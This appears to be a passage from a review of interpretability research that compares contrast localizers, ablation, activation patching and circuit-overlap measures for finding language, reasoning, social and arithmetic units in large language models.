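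The selected units also responded much like the human language network to stimuli that weren't used to select them. They responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic equations, C++ code, or "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Random units showed a different pattern. The selected units also predicted recorded brain activity better than random units did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers used 0.5% or 1% of a model's units for the prediction.

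These results are good evidence that the units respond to something about language and that the models depend on them, but they don't show that the units serve only language. The researchers acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input and so fails any task given in words. People with brain damage can lose language but keep arithmetic, and there is no comparable evidence for these models.

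### Reasoning and social units

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the other two localizers on ten instruction-tuned models. To find reasoning units, they compared activations on 100 hard arithmetic problems, such as 151 + 192, with activations on 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units supported demanding thought, performance should have fallen most on the hardest questions. Three of the ten models clearly showed this pattern.

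For social reasoning, the researchers used ten false-belief stories and, as controls, ten false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game because of rain, and the game ends 5–3 while they are on the way home. In one control story, old novels describe a country as rich, but a plague has since ruined it. They tested the ablated models on short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent. In four of the ten models, ablating the selected units made answers about false beliefs worse than ablating random units did.

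Some of this inconsistency may come from the small number of stimuli. With ten stories per condition, about one unit in a hundred would have a t above 2.55 by chance, which requires a difference of 1.14 standard deviations between conditions. With 240 stimuli per condition, the same one-in-a-hundred cutoff requires a difference of only 0.21 standard deviations. With ten stories, a unit with a moderate but real preference for false-belief stories could therefore easily rank below many units that appear to prefer them by chance.

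The arithmetic contrast has a different flaw, because its hard problems contain larger numbers than its easy ones. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models and found that every one had MLP neurons whose activations closely followed the size of a number in the prompt. A localizer that compares 151 + 192 with 7 + 15 could select units that track size, even if they don't help solve the problem. A better contrast would use numbers of similar size in both sets of problems and require carrying digits in only one set.

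### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that the ablation results could reflect damage to outlier units, whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Models depend on these outliers so heavily that storing their values less precisely can be disastrous. Setting units to zero can in any case push activations outside their normal range. If the localizer tends to pick outliers, zeroing the units it picks would damage the model whether or not they had any special role in language.

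The t-test weakens one part of this argument, because a large activation alone does not give a unit a high rank. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 scales the numerator and denominator of t equally, so t stays the same. But an outlier can still rank highly if its activation differs reliably between sentences and non-words, perhaps for a reason as general as how predictable the text is.

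Other work confirms that a very small ablation can disable a model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal caused a collapse, and found sets of 3 to 45 neurons. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing such a set reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming. The neurons had this effect only in combination. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any one of four critical neurons barely changed the perplexity of about 18, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

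It is unclear whether these neurons are the outliers Hanna and colleagues have in mind. Qin and colleagues argue that they are not, because the collapse is the same at different levels of numerical precision and because ranking neurons by activation size did not find them. The precision test rules out a rounding problem, but it does not measure how large the neurons' activations are. Either way, the study shows a weakness in the comparison with random units. If a model has four critical units, a random 1% of its units will include all four only about once in 100 million draws, so the random ablation would almost always look harmless, even if the localizer had found only these four units.

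Several controls would answer the objection better:

- Researchers could ablate random units whose activations are as large as those of the selected ones.
- They could replace activations with their average, or with values from another text, instead of zero.
- They could shuffle the labels of the two conditions and repeat the selection. If the same units still came out on top, the contrast would not be the reason.
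- They could test the ablated model on something outside the domain, in a form that it can still process.

The last of these is hardest for language because every test of a language model uses text. It is easier for arithmetic and theory of mind, since a model could lose either ability and keep the other.

### A larger test of the reasoning and social localizers

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. Two of them had also worked on the original study. They tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which also accept images), ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They reused that study's ten pairs of false-belief and false-photograph stories and its contrast between hard and easy arithmetic. In each model they zeroed the top 1% of units, then compared the result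 with zeroing the 1% least active on the task and with zeroing 15 random selections.

On three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematical reasoning, removing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did. On one of the mathematics tests, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer reduced performance more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

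This is the opposite of what we would expect if the units were specialized. It doesn't prove that models lack such units, because a comparison across 11 models can miss a modest effect, and one across five can miss a fairly large one. The two studies also scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability, whereas Jamaa and colleagues required the model to write its choice. An ablated model might still give the right option the highest probability but fail to write it in the required form, which could add noise to every condition and hide a difference between them.

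Jamaa and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The stimuli may cover too little of each domain, since the arithmetic set contains only addition and subtraction and the social set has only ten stories of each kind. The relevant computation may also happen inside the transformer blocks, where a localizer that reads only each block's output cannot separate it from everything else in the residual stream.

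### Units for grammar

Localizers have worked better for narrower skills with more closely matched stimuli. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for units behind 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven models. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed as little as possible, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". This controls for much more than comparing sentences with non-words does, because topic, length and nearly all the words stay the same.

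They first checked whether the selection was stable by splitting the 1,000 pairs into halves, finding the top 1% of units in each half, and measuring the overlap between the two sets. The overlap ranged from 63% to 95% across phenomena, compared with 1% for random sets. When they repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, with a random half labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%. Outliers that rank highly whatever the contrast would have appeared in both sets, so this result is evidence against the simplest version of the outlier objection.

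The researchers then used half the pairs to select units and tested the ablated models on the other half. Accuracy at preferring the grammatical sentence fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. Ablating the selected units still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones when the researchers replaced activations with their average instead of zero. Zeroing therefore cannot alone explain the result, though the selected units could still include an outlier that does distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

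The loss varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral to 0.76 in DeepSeek. The other four lost between about 4 and 5.5 points. Losses were also no larger for phenomena with more stable units. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a grammatical error even when the model hardly depends on that unit to judge sentences.

Different kinds of grammatical agreement shared units. The sets of units for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement, and agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to overlapped by 15–23% on average, but they overlapped by only 6–8% with the sets for other kinds of grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a single set of units for all grammar. Russian and Chinese also had overlapping units for some kinds of agreement. Across 57 languages in Gemma, pairs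 with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (correlation 0.46).

As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but left it grammatical. The units that responded to this change had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units. That is slightly less than the overlap among different kinds of agreement, but more than the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word, and the researchers say that syntax and meaning remain hard to separate.

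### Theory of mind and pragmatics

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) returned to theory of mind with much more material. They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind as for pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stimuli modelled on earlier brain-imaging experiments, in four sets: false beliefs and desires, communicative intentions, beliefs in economic games, and moral responsibility.

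In the economic games, the target and control conditions can be very similar. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he now has. Both questions are about the same story, so differences in the story's wording cannot explain a difference in activation.

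From these sets the researchers built eight localizers and applied them to 20 models. Some localizers were stricter than others, requiring a unit to respond more to every target condition than to every control condition. The researchers zeroed at most 1% of the units and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of units that had responded least to the contrast. Averaged over all models and localizers, the statistical model gave these effects, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

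| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) |
| Extra loss on theory of mind compared with the control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Loss on pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) |
| Extra loss on pragmatics compared with the control units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Loss on general language tests | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Extra loss on pragmatics compared with general language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) |

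The first four intervals exclude zero, so the selected units matter for both abilities, and more than the control units do. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. But zeroing the control units caused about three quarters as much loss as zeroing the selected units. It is also unclear whether the selected units are specific to social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language, and the last two rows do not clearly support this.

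The results also depend on the localizer. The localizers built from false beliefs and desires and from economic games produced most of the effect. The one for communicative intentions should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but it did no more damage than its control, which the researchers call puzzling.

The shared units may instead track the state of a story, which social reasoning also uses. In further tests, ablating the units that the more successful localizers selected harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Entity tracking means following where objects are, such as which items are in which of several boxes. A model needs this skill to answer a question about where a character will look for his keys, even if it has no special machinery for beliefs.

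### Localizers and activation patching compared

Both methods compare two kinds of input, but they measure different things.

| | Contrast localizer | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between inputs | The domain, averaged over many texts | Usually one detail of a matched pair of prompts |
| Measurement | Each unit's activation | The model's output |
| Cost of testing 131,072 units | One run per text | One run per unit and prompt pair, unless researchers estimate the effects with gradients |
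| Meaning of a positive result | The unit's activation differs between the conditions | Changing the unit changes the output |

Suppose a model reads two false-belief stories about Tom's keys and a control story about a photograph of the keys. Unit A signals that the story is about a belief. Unit B represents where Tom believes the keys are, or where the photograph shows them.

| | Tom thinks "bowl" | Tom thinks "drawer" | Photograph, average | Belief stories, average |
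|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Unit B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A localizer selects unit A and misses unit B, because B's average is the same in both conditions. In patching from the first belief story into the second, copying unit A changes nothing, because its value is 3 in both stories. Copying unit B changes its value from 1 to 3, which moves the model's answer towards "bowl" if later layers use that value. A localizer is better suited to finding units that are more active throughout a domain, while patching can find those that carry the particular content of an answer, so the two methods could select entirely different units in the same model without either being wrong.

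A localizer shows only a correlation, so a unit it selects might have no effect on the model's answer. Ablation can test this, but researchers usually ablate the whole set at once. A large drop in performance then shows that the model depends on something in the set, but not which units matter or whether the set is sufficient. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a review of neuroscience methods that could help interpret AI models, place both functional localization and causal manipulation at the level of implementation, which they distinguish from the level of the algorithm.

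Ranking units by activity and ranking them by influence on the output can also lead to different conclusions. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, zeroed them, and checked whether the model's predictions got worse mainly in that language. When they ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of influence, the effect was significant for Chinese in all 17 models but for English in only five. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activation, and the effect was significant for each language in seven. A researcher who used only the gradient-based ranking might conclude that most models have no separate neurons for English.

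The same study shows why researchers should select units on one set of examples and evaluate them on another. In one representative model, the selectivity of single neurons for concepts such as Paris was about 6 on the examples used to choose them, but about 2 on new ones. On the new examples, some of these neurons did worse than neurons chosen for meaningless groups of sentences.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared patching with a selection method from neuroscience other than a contrast localizer. They scored each attention head by how closely its responses to eight abstract patterns resembled EEG recordings (electrical measurements at the scalp) of people completing the same patterns. In one pattern, AAABAAA, the next element is B. They also scored each head by its estimated effect on the model's answer.

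The two scores were almost unrelated in all 17 models, with an average correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score. Removing the heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did. For the most brain-like heads, the largest extra drop was 12.8 points. The comparison favours patching, because patching selects heads for their effect on the same answers that the ablation test measures. But it shows that a head can resemble human brain activity during a task and still contribute little to the model's performance on it.

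Researchers could use a localizer to narrow the search and then patch the units it selects. For theory of mind, they could take two stories that differ only in whether Tom saw someone move his keys, and copy the selected units' activations from the model's run on one story into its run on the other. If these units carry the model's representation of Tom's belief, the patch should change its answer about where he will look but not its answer about where the keys are. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that a more precise account of the units' causal role would require patching and circuit discovery.

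## Do different kinds of knowledge use different parts of a model?

Localizers for reasoning and social understanding gave mixed results, partly because a unit can respond to a domain without having much effect on the model's answers. Other researchers have instead used causal methods to find the components that affect a model's answers on each of several tasks, then checked whether similar tasks depend on the same components. Most of these tasks test broad skills, such as grammar or arithmetic, and few test recall of single facts.

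### Two ways to compare circuits

If A and B are the sets of edges in the circuits for two tasks, their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one circuit has 100 edges, the other has 60, and they share 20. Together they contain 140 different edges, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 20/140 ≈ 0.14. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the IoU would be only 60/100 = 0.6. Some overlap also arises by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 2% of a model's edges have an IoU of about 0.01.

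Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. For example, researchers can test the circuit for subject-verb agreement on prompts about capital cities. If the logit difference on these prompts is 3 in the full model, −1 in the fully corrupted model and 0 with the agreement circuit, the cross-task faithfulness is (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25.

The two measures can disagree because IoU counts every edge equally. Suppose naming a capital requires all five edges in a chain. A circuit with only four of them overlaps heavily with the chain but recovers none of the performance. Conversely, if a few edges account for most of a large circuit's performance, another circuit that shares only those edges can perform much of the task despite the low overlap.

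### Grammar and other uses of language

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues tested a distinction that Mahowald and colleagues had drawn between two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, while functional competence means using language for tasks such as reasoning, recalling facts or following a story. The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, forming plurals of invented words, and naming the category that roses belong to. The five functional tasks included indirect object identification, tracking which box an object is in, and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

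If models had a single language network like the one neuroscientists describe in the brain, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the circuits for other tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions |

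Formal circuits overlapped with functional circuits almost as much as with each other, which gives little support to this idea. But circuits performed better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single units instead of edges. Still, a typical formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task (a median of 0.11).

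The two factual tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, formed a group separate from both the formal tasks and the other functional ones. Their circuits had an IoU of 0.43.

Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers, and most of the edges shared by all circuits ran between MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone". Removing it cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. To check whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones only because the functional tasks use English sentences, they also tested Llama-3 on two tasks without sentences, doing sums and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

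### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper division. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different brain network, but many of the tasks lack brain-imaging data.

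Each task consisted of minimal pairs, in which a small change to the problem changes the answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =", and in a question about how Ali feels, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition". The researchers used attribution patching to estimate each MLP neuron's effect on the answer, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

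The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks therefore share about 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Random sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers took those selected for one task and changed their values while the model performed another task. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the other version of the problem. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

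| Domain | Tasks | IoU within the domain | IoU with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

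Formal reasoning supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs, so the overall averages mostly reflect that domain. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in lost accuracy was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses also depends on the intervention, because activations from the other version of a problem push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, inserting those activations reduced accuracy on formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, but replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages reduced it by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Accuracy fell less on tasks in other domains in each case, so the specialization does not depend on the method. But the small losses with averages suggest that the model can solve most of these problems without the information these neurons carry.

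Neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although many language neurons were also in early layers.

### Could shared vocabulary explain the division?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same neurons for two tasks because they share vocabulary, even if it solves them in different ways.

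Han and colleagues checked this by also grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best grouping by prompt similarity, which used sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), scored 0.39. Grouping by word counts scored 0.12.

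The researchers also found that two tasks in the same domain had a higher neuron overlap than the similarity of their prompts predicted, but the size of the difference depended on how they measured similarity. It was 0.38 standard deviations with word counts and 0.14 with sentence embeddings, so meaning seems to account for more of the pattern than vocabulary alone.

As another control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both versions of a problem right for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3–9% of the pairs in the other domains. Its neurons showed a division between language and the other domains, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the division among kinds of reasoning depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

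That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2 is a weak control because it also differs from the other models in size and training. On most reasoning pairs, it ranked the same answer higher for both versions, so there was little correct behaviour to explain with attribution patching. A large model that could interpret the prompts but not solve the problems would be a better comparison.

The controls also compare only the prompts. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and tasks in the same domain often require the same kind of answer. Most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number, and three of the social tasks end in an emotion. Some of the shared neurons might simply promote numbers or emotion words. Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads that work in a similar way, promoting many possible answers of the right type.

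### Arithmetic in digits and in words

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) controlled for vocabulary more directly. The researchers gave models the same sums in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"), with the answers in the same format. In another task, the models saw the sum in digits but only had to spell it out. The researchers compared circuits for these and other arithmetic tasks with circuits for language tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the 2.5% of edges with the highest scores.

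The table shows how well some of the circuits from Qwen3-8B performed each task. A circuit may not reach 1 even on its own task, because the researchers fixed its size in advance.

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
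| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit found for sums written in words did as well on sums written in digits as the circuit found for digit sums. The symbols in the prompt and answer can't explain this result, so it partly addresses the concern about shared answers in the 46-task study.

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. In this model, though, the separation is much clearer in one direction. The arithmetic circuits recovered none of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but the agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of its performance on sums in digits, 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovered. In Gemma-2-2B, the agreement circuit recovered only 0.02 on sums in digits. The spelling-out circuit also performed sums fairly well. This transfer weakened when the researchers used the smallest circuits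 that reached 85% faithfulness, so they think the fixed circuit size may have added edges that spelling does not need.

They also looked for a shared mechanism where one seemed most likely, in parsing sentences and parsing sums, but each task's circuit scored much lower on the other task than that task's own circuit did. Sentences and sums both have a nested structure, so a model might use the same components to work out that "many" goes with "students" in "many students study" and that 2 * 5 comes first in "6 + 2 * 5". On sums, the sentence circuit scored 0.18 and the sum circuit scored 0.57. On sentences, the sum circuit scored 0.14 and the sentence circuit scored 0.69.

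The circuit for parsing sums was also poor at calculating them, with a score of 0.24. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may rely on memorized results or a collection of heuristics instead of working out the order of operations first, as people do.

### Why the studies differ

The choice of component probably explains much of the difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of single MLP neurons, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They removed circuits by setting them to zero. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy more than removing other tasks' circuits did, by 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and layers and 29.4 points for circuits of neurons.

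An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer without using the same neurons. Comparing the edges between components can also miss this difference, because an edge carries a layer's entire output. Hanna and colleagues tried a finer division, but their "neurons" are coordinates of a component's output vector, whereas Han and colleagues used the neurons inside MLP layers. Arora and colleagues found that this choice matters a lot for the size of circuits.

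Model size is a less convincing explanation. GPT-2 lacked the finer division, but Li and Subramani found highly task-specific neurons in models no larger than those Hanna and colleagues studied.

The result also depends on the threshold. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.05% of neurons, the IoU was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. When they kept the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times as high, so a sharp division among the most important neurons can become faint in a larger set. The IoUs at 5% were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 and 0.11. This may be a coincidence, since Han's study counted neurons and Hanna's counted edges.

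With only ten tasks, the result also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Han and colleagues' language domain contained six grammar tasks, four of which tested agreement between a noun and a determiner or a pronoun. This similarity makes a high overlap more likely. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for different tests of determiner-noun agreement overlapped by 69% on average, while tests within some other traditional grammar categories, such as quantifiers, shared hardly any units. They measured the share of one set that also appears in the other, which gives higher numbers than IoU. For sets of equal size, a 69% share is an IoU of about 0.53.

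A low IoU is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for two versions of the same task overlap. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each version. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 remained faithful when exchanged in both directions, 86 in only one direction and seven in neither. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way, so an IoU well below 1 is normal even for a single task.

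Researchers can also mistake several mechanisms for one, because a single faithful circuit can contain more than one. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found separately for the two tasks scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. A circuit for a broad task such as "social reasoning" may likewise combine several mechanisms.

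The method used to score components can affect which ones are found more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two gradient-based methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average IoU of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks had an average of 0.56. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons of raw overlaps between studies.

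Researchers who use other methods also disagree about how localized the specialization is. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, a network analysis of models and cognitive skills, reports that modules form distinct clusters but lack the highly localized specialization seen in some brains.

### Specialized neurons and single facts

None of this evidence shows that a model keeps its facts about, say, geography in one set of neurons. The 46-task study by Han and colleagues had no domain for factual recall, and it scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. It would therefore miss even highly specialized neurons that retrieve a fact at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues found their early site.

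Hanna and colleagues' circuit for capitals is more relevant, but it is based on effects averaged over 500 examples. It probably includes the connections the model uses for many countries, such as those that attention uses to bring the capital to the end of the prompt. A connection that matters only for France would have little effect on the average. The circuit can therefore show how the model recalls capitals in general without showing where it holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

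Li and Subramani's results suggest that such averages can hide large differences between examples. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then counted the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. These recurring components made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit when the components were heads and MLP layers, but only 4% when they were neurons. Two questions of the same kind may therefore depend on mostly different neurons. The low overlap could arise because different facts involve different neurons, but it could also come from differences in wording or errors in the gradient estimates.

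Two tasks can also use the same component in different ways. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that listed facts about a small network, such as whether A connects to B and whether B connects to C, with an instruction to report one of them. They then left the prompt unchanged but altered an early activation to match an instruction to report the other fact. The same attention heads now responded mainly to the other fact, and their effects on later components changed too. These facts came from the prompt rather than the model's weights, but the result shows that a head in two circuits may carry different information in each.

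Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to change one fact may affect other tasks that use the same matrix. The risk is smaller for a rank-one edit such as ROME than for removing a whole layer, because a grammar task can rely on the edited layer without producing keys that overlap much with the edited fact's key.
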